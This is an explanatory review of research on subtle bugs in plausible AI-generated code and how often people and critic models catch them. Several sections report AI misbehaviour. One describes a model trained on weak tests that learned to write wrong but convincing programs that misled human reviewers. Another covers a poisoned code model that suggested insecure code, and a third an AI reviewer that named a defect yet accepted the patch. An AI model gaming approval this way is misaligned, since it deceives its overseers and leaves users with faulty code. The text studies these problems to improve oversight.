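# Detecting subtle errors in plausible-looking generated code

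## How can generated code look right and be wrong?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text, including much of the world's public source code. It writes runnable code in response to a request in ordinary English. Programmers use such models to complete lines, write whole functions and, with coding agents, change several files of a project at once. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow poll in which 84% of developers used or planned to use AI tools, while 46% distrusted the output and 33% trusted it.

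Most generated code is plausible, meaning that it runs, follows the conventions of its language and looks correct to a reader, whether or not it is correct. A subtle error is a fault that leaves the code running and giving the right results on ordinary inputs, so a quick read or simple test won't reveal it. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024), one of several studies to note the problem, reports that generated code can appear correct at first glance and deceive its users, depending on how complex the code is and how experienced they are.

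### How a model writes code

In pre-training, the first stage of building a code model, the model learns to continue text. The text is split into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols such as a bracket. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens before it, and training raises the probability of the token that the human author wrote. To produce new code, the software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats until the program is complete. This kind of pre-training doesn't run the code. It rewards the model for resembling what programmers write, including their sensible variable names, tidy indentation and familiar idioms. This resemblance explains the complaint by the software engineering researcher Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, that a series of likely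 tokens looks correct even when it is faulty.

A model can assign a higher probability to a wrong program than to a correct one, as CodeLlama 7B, a small open model from 2023, did in an example from Ribeiro and Devanbu's *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025). The task was to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Python counts positions from 0, so a correct program checks positions 0, 2, 4 and so on. The wrong program started at position 1, so it added up the odd numbers in the odd positions. Asking the model how confident it was in each program did not rank the correct one first either. This is a single example on an old model, but *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) also found no meaningful correlation between the probabilities a model gave its programs and whether they were correct. Ribeiro and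 Devanbu did find a better signal in the model's internal activations, but someone reading the finished code can't see those.

Later stages of training do take correctness into account, but they rely on two imperfect measures of it. One is human opinion. Usually, people write sample answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of its answers. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and engineers adjust the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Raters who miss a bug judge the program as if it were correct.

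The other way to judge code is with unit tests, short pieces of code that each run a function on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one. If a suite has *n* tests and a program passes *m* of them, the reward can be *m*/*n*. That reward depends only on the inputs in the suite, but the program has to work on every input anyone may give it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this difference a coverage gap. A program that fails only on untested inputs still gets the full reward.

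Researchers also use tests to measure progress. The standard score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, have risen from single digits to over 95%. The improvement is real but probably uneven, because training against tests removes the errors that tests expose. The errors left in a strong model's code should therefore be fewer and, if anything, harder to see.

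In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) first watched how people checked programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The researchers then rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, as a stand-in for a human rating. Before this training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that a reviewer wrote. Afterwards, some of its wrong programs passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests. The researchers had not asked the model to mislead anyone, and they had not used the reviewers' own tests in the training.

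### A page count that loses an item

Suppose an online shop shows 10 items per page and needs a function to calculate the number of pages. A model writes one that returns `total // size`, which in Python divides and rounds down. For 100 items, the function correctly returns 10. For 101 items, it also returns 10 when it should round up to 11, so the last item doesn't appear on any page.

A function might calculate the number of pages by dividing the number of items by the page size and rounding down. At 10 items a page, the result is one too low for nine out of ten totals, because it leaves out the last, partly filled page. Someone who tests the function with 100 items, and then perhaps with 50, will miss the error because both totals are multiples of 10.

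The missing item is a silent error, meaning a wrong result with no crash or error message. If somebody set the page size to 0, the same line would cause a loud error by stopping the program with a division error. Gao and colleagues similarly describe logic bugs in generated code as faults that let a program run but produce incorrect results.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines patches (proposed changes to existing code) that AI tools wrote to fix reported problems in public Python projects. In one report, SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, failed to create an ordinary point in the plane when a setting called "evaluate" was off. The error message said that imaginary coordinates are not permitted, although the coordinates were real. The tool's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off.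 This removed the error and the tests passed, but SymPy would now also accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The human developer had instead corrected the check to test whether the imaginary part was zero. To tell which patch is right, a reviewer has to look beyond the changed lines and know how two other functions in the library behave.

Wang and colleagues searched for such cases by having a model write new tests that would give different results for the generated patch and the human one. Of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix. These differences were not necessarily errors, because many of the problem reports were vague. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that about 11% of the passing patches were incorrect. That figure describes older tools that are now well behind the best.

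### What a reviewer does

In code review, an author submits a change, automated checks run, and a second person reads the altered lines, comments on them, and either accepts the change into the project or sends it back. Spinellis points out that a person writing non-trivial code by hand has to understand the system first to make progress, but this requirement is missing when a model writes the code. A person approving a generated change that has already passed its checks may wrongly believe they understand it, and no step in the process will reveal the mistake.

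A reviewer's rejection of a code change is weak evidence that they found a bug, because reviewers also reject changes for poor quality and their verdicts can be inconsistent. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. For each rejection, the maintainers said whether the main reason was that the change failed at its purpose, broke other code or was of poor quality. After adjusting for the reviewers' inconsistency, METR found that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that had passed automated tests. The adjustment was large because METR had mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them again.

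Even where correctness is the only question, a programmer has to notice an error, locate it and repair it, and can succeed at one of these tasks but fail at another. In the shop example, a customer's complaint about a missing item alerts the programmer to the problem. The programmer then has to trace it to the line with the division, which may be several files away from the page the customer saw. Even after finding that line, the programmer could replace one subtle error with another. Adding one to the result, `total // size + 1`, correctly gives 11 pages for 101 items, but it also gives 11 pages for 100 items, the last of them empty.

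An online survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, summarised by Gao and colleagues, covered diagnosing and fixing bugs separately. Respondents found most kinds of bug easy to identify, though omitted edge cases were among the exceptions. Bugs that came from misunderstanding the request were harder to fix. *RepoDebug* (2025) tested models instead of people on whether code contained an error, which line it was on, and what the line should have been. The models were generally worse at locating the error than at producing a plausible fix, and sometimes repaired a line they had failed to identify.

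A model reviewing code can also notice a defect and still accept the patch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models as reviewers of plausible but wrong patches. At its high effort setting, Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. It may have judged that the request did not require the behaviour in question, but the study did not determine whether this was the reason. A count of accepted patches would not distinguish those 16 reviews from the ones in which the model missed the defect.

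### False acceptances and false alarms

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that a reviewer judges correct, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct programs that a reviewer judges wrong. Papers often use "false positive" for one or the other, depending on whether "positive" means the code is correct or has a bug. Wen and colleagues use it for false acceptance.

Neither rate gives the number that a project cares about most, which is how much of the accepted code is wrong. That also depends on how much wrong code arrives. Say that 100 changes come in and 20 are wrong. The reviewer accepts 40% of the wrong ones, which lets 8 through, and rejects 10% of the 80 right ones, which leaves 72. The project takes in 80 changes, of which 8, or 10%, are wrong. Now give the same reviewer a better model, with 10 wrong changes in 100:

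| Out of 100 changes | 20 are wrong | 10 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted | 8 | 4 |
| Right, accepted | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong, rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Right, rejected | 8 | 9 |
| Share of accepted changes that are wrong | 8 of 80 (10%) | 4 of 85 (about 5%) |
| Share of rejected changes that are right | 8 of 20 (40%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |

In general, if *w* is the share of incoming changes that are wrong, *a* the false acceptance rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of accepted changes that are wrong is *wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)). The reviewer in the table does not improve between the two columns, yet the share of accepted changes that are wrong falls by about half. Most of the reviewer's objections in the second column are mistaken.

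Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. If 10 of 100 changes are wrong, the reviewer gives the right verdict on 87, while someone who approved everything unread would be right on 90. Wen and colleagues report both an overall measure, the evaluation error rate, and the false acceptance rate, and the two should be read separately.

### Planted and natural errors

To compute a false acceptance rate, an experimenter must know which programs are wrong. One way to know is to add errors on purpose, called planted errors. Natural errors are those the model makes while trying to do the task.

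McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used both planted and natural bugs. For the planted set, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The researchers also asked the contractors to check that a critic model, a language model that points out faults in code, missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural set came from ordinary ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked down for a clear fault.

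The planted bugs were harder for people to find and, on average, more severe than the natural ones. This is weak evidence about the errors models make in general, because the contractors were trying to make their bugs hard to find and the natural set contained only bugs that a person had already caught.

Planting faults in code works well for comparisons because the experimenter knows where the fault is, can show the identical fault to people working under different conditions, and can check whether a reviewer named that fault or rejected the program for some other reason. Planting does not measure how often models make such errors, and the detection rate depends partly on how well the fault was hidden. If a model wrote the underlying code, that code may also contain natural errors, and a reviewer who flags one can appear to be raising a false alarm.

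Natural errors are the ones users encounter, and only a study of them can show how many reach the reader and get past review. The difficulty in such a study is deciding what counts as wrong. Wen and colleagues relied on test suites averaging 34 tests per problem, far more than their reviewers wrote, but these can still miss errors. Wang and colleagues examined a benchmark that ran only the test files that developers had changed for each fix. When they ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches that the benchmark had counted as correct failed.

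## How often do people find errors planted in generated code?

How often people find planted errors depends heavily on what they know before they start reading. Professional developers with no reason to distrust their coding assistant accepted most of the security flaws researchers had planted in its suggestions. Students who could see that a program failed its tests did much better. When they first encountered a planted error and chose to edit the code, they got it working 92% of the time. In OpenAI's 2024 study, paid reviewers who were looking for faults but had no sign of where they were found fewer than the models did.

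### Paid reviewers and critic models

McAleese and colleagues had contractors hide subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and gave the altered answers to other contractors to review. Most of the answers were short pieces of Python. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the language and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each answer. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They declined only 4% of tasks, typically because the task was broken or not in English. Each reviewer wrote a critique, a set of comments on what was wrong with the code.

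Two models also wrote critiques. One was ChatGPT, prompted to look for faults. The other was CriticGPT, a GPT-4-class model that OpenAI trained to write critiques, mostly using code with planted bugs. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same answer side by side, without knowing who or what wrote them. Using a description of the planted bug, they scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed the bug out.

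Both models caught substantially more planted bugs than the people did, though the paper's text gives no percentage for the people. Contractors also preferred the model-written critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

The researchers read the human critiques to see why people did worse, and gave three reasons. The most important was that people working without a model made fewer comments. The next was a lack of specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library the code used. Finally, some of the planted bugs were very hard to spot.

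This measure doesn't penalize false alarms, so a critic that lists ten suspected bugs gets credit if one of them is the planted bug, even if the other nine are wrong. The chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims in a critique, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. People invented far fewer bugs than either model and made fewer trivial complaints, so some of the models' lead may reflect a greater tendency to raise false alarms, though the study doesn't show how much.

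CriticGPT also had the advantage of training on the kind of bug that contractors plant, and it learned to leave out types of error that were rare in its training data. This can't explain the whole result, because ChatGPT, which didn't have the special training, also beat the people. If anything, the choice of bugs made the task harder for the models, since the contractors had checked their bugs against a critic model and not against another person.

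McAleese and colleagues were confident that some people could have outperformed these models, but they considered their reviewers representative of the experienced contractors whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. If so, some of the programs those raters approved during training probably contained bugs too.

The models' lead was smaller on natural errors. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. People had already caught every bug in this set, which probably helped the human side. Contractors also judged the whole critique, including its accuracy and length, so the 63% isn't a detection rate.

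In one published example, GPT-4 was asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. Its solution checked whether the file's full path began with the text `/safedir`. This correctly accepts `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses `/home/notes.txt`, but it also accepts `/safedir-old/notes.txt`, which is in a different folder. CriticGPT caught the flaw, though in the same critique it overstated how serious some other problems were.

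### Reviewers with a critic's help

OpenAI also gave contractors critiques written by CriticGPT and let them keep, reword or delete its comments, or add their own. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones.

On the natural errors, people with CriticGPT's help wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, meaning they left out fewer serious problems. Raters preferred the assisted critiques in 60% of comparisons. The assisted critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, so the people seem to have contributed mainly by deleting bad comments. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's but more than those of people working alone, so some of CriticGPT's invented bugs got past the people checking them.

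The help did not extend to hard problems. In a separate experiment, contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two ChatGPT solutions to a programming-contest problem passed the tests, without running the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and a critique from an early critic model made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find each pair but only one critique per solution.

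OpenAI ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that there was a problem and that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the first group included only answers the critic had flagged.

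These models are now more than two years old. Newer ones are much better at coding but still miss errors in plausible code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Claude models let a wrong patch through in 106 reviews without raising any concern.

### Students who knew the code was wrong

A much larger experiment took place in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland in 2025. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,636 sessions from 917 students, each session covering one student's work on one task. The students described each task in English to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which wrote the program.

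Before a student saw the program, the researchers' software ran it against hidden tests. If it failed, the student received it unchanged, with its natural error. If it passed, the software sent it back to the same model with instructions to add a realistic bug, and the model proposed five faulty versions. The student received the first version that compiled but failed the tests. If none of the five qualified, the student received the correct program, which happened in about 7% of turns. (A turn is a student's response to one message from the model.)

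The planted bugs were usually changes to a single line. In a task to count the negative numbers in a list, one faulty version added two to the count for each negative number, and another never set the count to zero before starting. In a task to find the position of the last zero in a list, one version returned that position plus one. In a binary addition task, one version carried the remainder instead of the overflow to the next column.

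These programs looked close to correct, but many of the bugs weren't subtle errors in the sense used here. For example, a program that counts every negative number twice is wrong on any list that contains a negative number.

The instructions also warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully and edit it where necessary. When students ran the program, they saw a test that it failed. They didn't have to notice on their own that something was wrong, so the study measures how well they could locate and repair an error, not how often they would have accepted the program without the tests.

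The software didn't tell students whether an error was planted or natural, yet they responded differently to the two. These are the figures for the first program in a session, when that program was faulty:

| | Planted error | Natural error |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
| Student wrote a new prompt first | 31% | 52% |
| Success after editing | 92% | 63% |
| Success after a new prompt | 88% | 43% |
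| Immediate success overall | 90% | 51% |

The 90% figure overstates how many students found the planted error. Pădurean and colleagues counted a new prompt as successful if the model's next program was correct before the software added another bug. But errors were planted only in correct programs, so the model had already solved the task once, and a student who hadn't found the error could still succeed with any prompt that didn't mislead the model. Students immediately repaired the code by editing it themselves in about 62% of these first encounters (92% of 68%).

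Repairing a planted error also took less work, with a median edit of 4 characters compared with 24 for a natural error. Natural errors often came from a prompt that left something out or described the task wrongly. Students who wrote a new prompt for these commonly corrected the function's inputs and outputs or added missing requirements. With planted errors, they more often told the model how to fix the code.

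Planted errors may not generally be easier to find than natural ones. The software planted them only in programs that were otherwise correct, so a small repair was always enough. The mix of planted and natural errors also differed between tasks. In binary addition, which had the lowest success rate, 89% of turns involved a natural error, so the combined figures partly compare easy tasks with a hard one. However, the gap in immediate success appeared separately in each of the other four tasks.

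Afterwards, just over half of the students agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix. About 64% agreed that they understood their own code better than code from a model.

### Developers who suspected nothing

Researchers can instead plant an error without telling participants. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) tested 30 professional developers from three companies, who had an average of ten years' programming experience. Twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity. The researchers had "poisoned" a code model by training it on insecure examples so that it would suggest insecure code in response to certain requests. They did not tell the developers about this or mention that the study was about security.

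Each developer completed three tasks: encrypting personal data, looking up records in a database and finding the internet address of a website. Ten developers described what they needed and received a block of code from the poisoned model. Another ten used the model only to complete lines as they typed, and the last ten had no AI tool. The planted flaws were subtle because the code worked on ordinary inputs but left a security hole that only an attacker would exploit.

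In every task, most of the developers who received whole blocks of code accepted the planted flaw. They usually skimmed the suggestion and made no significant changes. In interviews, they said they had mainly checked the code's logic, and four weren't confident that they understood it. These four pasted it in and checked that the output met the requirements, which can't reveal a flaw that doesn't affect the output.

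Experience in security helped some developers but not others. Two of the four security specialists in this group accepted every planted flaw, while the other two avoided some. One developer without a security background stopped using the tool for her last task because she had noticed that when she went to it first, she considered only the solution it suggested.

The line-completion group accepted fewer of the planted flaws, partly because many of them bypassed the model at first by copying code from the web. Some accepted a flaw while they were trying to fix something else. One security specialist had chosen a secure encryption setting, but then accepted the tool's insecure one while dealing with an unrelated error.

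The group with no AI tool provides a baseline for judging the assistant's effect. On most measures, these developers wrote clearly less insecure code than those who received whole blocks. The exception was the database task, where nearly everyone wrote insecure code with or without the tool. A developer who would make the same mistake unaided is unlikely to spot it in a suggestion.

Many programmers can't find this kind of flaw even when they know it is there. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people online, mostly computer science students, and showed them two short pieces of code, each with a security flaw. When asked to identify the vulnerable lines, 41% got the first right, 18% got the second right and 8% got both. Telling the developers in the main study to look for security flaws would probably have helped, but these scores suggest that many would still have missed some.

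### Newer studies

The poisoned model was small and weak even by the standards of 2023, and developers' habits have changed a lot since then. Repeating the experiment with current coding agents would be valuable, but a search of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which professional developers had to find errors planted in generated code.

The closest recent experiment used errors that a model had made itself, rather than planted ones. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied 86 Python programmers with a range of occupations and experience. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result has the properties it should, and stops the program if it doesn't. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a model-written assertion, and had to say whether the assertion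 was correct.

Half of the assertions were wrong, and some of the wrong ones were very plausible. For example, one function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. Its assertion rebuilt this answer from the first list without removing repeats, so it rejected correct results whenever a shared element appeared more than once in that list.

Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, the latter about what they would have achieved by guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Judging a single line is a narrower task than reviewing a program. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and current models would probably make fewer errors of this kind. The result still suggests that people can miss a subtle error even when their only task is to look for one.

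### How planting affects the numbers

The person who plants an error decides how hard it is to find. OpenAI's check against a critic model removed many of the easy bugs. The Auckland software discarded any bug that the tests missed, which removed many of the hard ones. These filters alone could explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

An experiment with models as reviewers shows how large this effect can be. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used sets of five Python functions with one planted bug in each. The first set contained textbook mistakes, including an off-by-one error in splitting items into pages, similar to the online shop example. Claude found all five in every run. Another set contained bugs that a reviewer could recognise only with knowledge of the code's field, and the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. One of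 these functions used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the model flagged an assumption that the data was sorted and declared the implementation correct. The sets were very small, and people may find different bugs difficult, but an experimenter could evidently get a wide range of detection rates by choosing which bugs to plant.

Planted errors may also differ in kind from the ones that models make. Researchers who study software testing often insert artificial faults in programs automatically, and there is a lot of evidence that tests that catch these faults also tend to catch human programmers' mistakes. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) suggests that this relationship doesn't hold for mistakes in model-written code. Faults that a contractor or a language model plants may be more realistic than the traditional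 automatic ones in that study, but McAleese and colleagues still listed the difference between planted and natural errors as a key limitation of their own work. They suggested training models to plant the bugs, since the result should be closer to the mistakes models make on their own.

The researchers also tested whether edited programs showed signs of the editing. They trained classifiers to tell altered answers from unaltered ones, and small models did poorly at it. A reviewer was therefore unlikely to find the bugs just by looking for superficial signs of editing.

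Planting errors also changes how people read code. In OpenAI's evaluation, every program contained a known bug, and so did more than 90% of the programs that the Auckland students received. Someone who expects a bug in every program has more reason to keep looking after a first reading turns up nothing than a developer at work, who may review many correct changes in a row. Experiments with forewarned participants therefore probably overstate how many errors people find in ordinary work. None of these studies compared warned and unwarned groups on the same planted errors, so they can't show by how much.

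Warning people about errors doesn't make them reliable at finding them, though. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested ten marketing and sales professionals on eight analyses of sales data. They saw a model's explanation of each analysis but not the code, and the flaws arose naturally rather than being planted. Every task carried a note that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. The three best performers would receive a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Even so, the participants did not consistently detect any of the flaws, and all ten missed some serious ones. In one task, the model had to work out how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. The group was small and had no programming experience, but they didn't need any to notice that flaw.

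The detection rates in this section apply only to code that somebody reads, and in ordinary projects often nobody does. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated changes to GitHub projects with human-written changes to the same projects. Most of the AI-generated changes received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing for the rest. Human-written changes were more likely to be reviewed by people alone.

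## How often do people accept the errors that models make on their own?

Across three experiments, people accepted about 30% to 50% of the natural errors they saw, although they knew their task was to judge correctness. None of the experiments used a current model, and published studies of people judging whole programs from the newest models are hard to find, so these rates are better evidence about reviewers than about the code they review today. The Auckland students also saw natural errors, but Pădurean and colleagues showed them a failing test each time, so they never had to decide whether to accept a program.

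### Single lines from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In the most recent of the three, the 2026 experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers accepted 51% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones. The results varied widely by function. For a function that finds the elements common to two lists, only 10% of participants caught the wrong assertion, while 92% recognised the correct one. For a bracket-matching function, 82% caught the wrong assertion but only 18% recognised the correct one.

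People accepted about nine in ten assertions for the first function and rejected about eight in ten for the second, whether the assertion was right or wrong. Only about 14 people judged each assertion, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, a general habit of accepting assertions can't explain both results.

Another function in the experiment checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Kaufman and colleagues describe a model-written assertion for it that compares each number only with numbers that have a different value, instead of with every number in a different position. For the list 4, 4, the correct answer is yes because the two numbers are identical, but the assertion skips that pair and rejects that answer. In the experiment, 18% of participants caught the wrong assertion for this function.

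Participants took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Some of the extra time may have come after the participant had noticed something, so the difference may not mean that slower reading finds more errors. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. When these programmers decided an assertion was wrong, they often worked through an example that would make it fail, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had.

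The ten programmers got 11 of their 50 judgments wrong. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 judgments, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Hard assertions may have led people both to rely on intuition and to make mistakes. In the main experiment, the researchers found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice with assertions predicted accuracy.

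The 51% acceptance rate applies to a subset of the errors that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made. The researchers kept only functions for which the models had produced both a correct and an incorrect assertion, and they removed assertions that were trivial or very long.

### Programs before and after training for approval

In a study published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues had people judge whole programs. They compared programs from the same model before and after training that rewarded it for something close to human approval.

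The problems came from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic programming tasks. The model was DeepSeek-Coder 7B, which has seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was small even in 2024. The researchers first trained it to imitate correct solutions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score depended only on each problem's two simplest tests, meaning the two that the original model's programs passed most often.

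To check whether this score was a fair substitute for a person's opinion, the researchers compared it with reviewers' actual verdicts. The correlation was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Two reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other only slightly better, at 0.63. Passing the full set of tests correlated with reviewers' verdicts at 0.49, so passing two easy tests predicted approval better than being correct did.

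The reviewers were ten students with Python experience, mainly from computer science and electronic engineering. Wen and colleagues had hired twenty and dropped half after a practice round, for reasons such as submitting answers that looked like ChatGPT's or writing tests in the wrong format. The remaining ten were probably more careful than typical paid raters. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. They didn't know whether a program came from before or after the training, and no reviewer saw the same problem twice.

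For each program, reviewers chose a confidence of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% that it was correct. Anything above 50% counted as acceptance, so 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection. A correct verdict paid $9 at full confidence (0% or 100%) and $4 at partial confidence (25% or 75%). An incorrect verdict paid $1 at full confidence and $2 at partial confidence, and "unsure" always paid $2. Full confidence therefore had the highest expected pay for anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities.

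After the training, reviewers approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, but the share that were actually correct hardly changed. Reviewers also made more mistakes:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation error rate (all wrong verdicts) | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The false acceptance rate covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The sample had about 100 such problems, so reviewers accepted roughly 30 wrong programs from the original model and 48 from the trained one.

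Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so they hadn't become lazier. However, the average time was close to the ten-minute limit, so some reviewers may have needed more time.

### How the wrong programs got through

Some of the wrong programs that passed every test their reviewer wrote were far from correct. One program passed all four of its reviewer's tests, and the reviewer was certain it was right, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

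The programs had also become harder to read. For one problem, the original model had put the main logic in a short separate function, where reviewers could easily find the error. The trained model's solution had no such function and used complicated nested loops and conditions. Reviewers resorted to writing tests, and the program passed them all. But the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's.

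The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions (small functions that each do one part of the job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many different routes the computer can take through the code.

Finally, the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first. Reviewers often began by looking for lines that might crash on unusual inputs, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. In one problem, the program has to decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. Tickets cost 25 roubles, and each person has a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles.

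The original model's program looked up the notes of the previous two customers without checking that there were two. People easily spotted that line. The trained model's program checked that previous customers existed before looking up their notes. It was still wrong, but it passed all five tests its reviewer wrote.

These programs were hard to read, so they weren't plausible in the usual sense. Reviewers who struggled to follow the code ran it and accepted it because of a few test results. A tidy program can instead get past a reviewer who reads it but never runs it.

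### Why training for approval can favour hidden errors

If a reward depends on a reviewer's approval, a correct program earns the same score as a wrong one whose error the reviewer misses. Training discourages errors that reviewers notice, but the reward doesn't favor correct code over code with errors they miss.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 30 are correct, 50 have errors that reviewers always catch and 20 have errors that reviewers always miss. Training then removes half of the visible errors. The model might replace them with correct programs or with hidden errors:

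| Out of 100 programs | Before training | Visible errors become correct programs | Visible errors become hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 55 | 30 |
| Visible error, rejected | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Hidden error, accepted | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Total accepted | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| False acceptance rate | 20 of 70 (29%) | 20 of 45 (44%) | 45 of 70 (64%) |

Approval rises from 50 to 75 in both cases, so a developer who measures only approval can't tell them apart. The false acceptance rate also rises in both, even though the model in the middle column has improved and people accept no more wrong programs than before. A higher false acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of harm unless we also know how correctness changed.

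Wen and colleagues' result looks more like the last column, because approval rose with almost no change in correctness. They also calculated the false acceptance rate on problems the model got wrong both times, so the rate can't have risen just because visible errors had turned into correct programs.

The replacement the model learns probably depends on how hard the problem is for it. If it can write a correct solution, doing so reliably earns the reward, but otherwise it may be easier to write something that passes the two simple tests. A stronger model would then have the same difficulty on harder problems.

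In a second training run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing *all* of a problem's tests and had people judge its programs on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. Reviewers' confidence also matched the programs' correctness better. This suggests that the incomplete reward, rather than extra training by itself, caused much of the effect.

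Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier work, a similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them whenever a trigger appeared in the request. On the model that Wen and colleagues had trained, the probe did little better than chance. A method that works on deliberately created flaws may not work on errors that models make on their own.

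### How much weight the result can bear

Nine of the ten reviewers made more mistakes after the training, but the statistical evidence for the programming result is weak. If the training had made no difference to reviewers' error rates, the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed would have been 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The reward was also simulated. Wen and colleagues based it on how their own reviewers tested programs, so the training targeted those reviewers' habits unusually closely. A commercial developer would normally learn a reward from many people's preferences and would often use much larger sets of tests.

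The most detailed critique is *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. They mainly examined another experiment in the original paper, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. That experiment also found a large increase in false acceptances.

Chandna and colleagues read the code and found that it cut the stories off very early. In more than 85% of cases, the part the model saw didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The separate model that scored the answers didn't see the story at all. Under those conditions, the first model could do little except guess and argue persuasively.

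They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and changed the prompts. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%, the level expected from guessing between two answers. This fits the idea that a model rewarded for approval will often learn to answer correctly when it can.

The critique is less damaging to the programming experiment. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut short about a third of the programming prompts and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be harder for people to read. But they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human evaluations, so they can't say how much difference the limits made.

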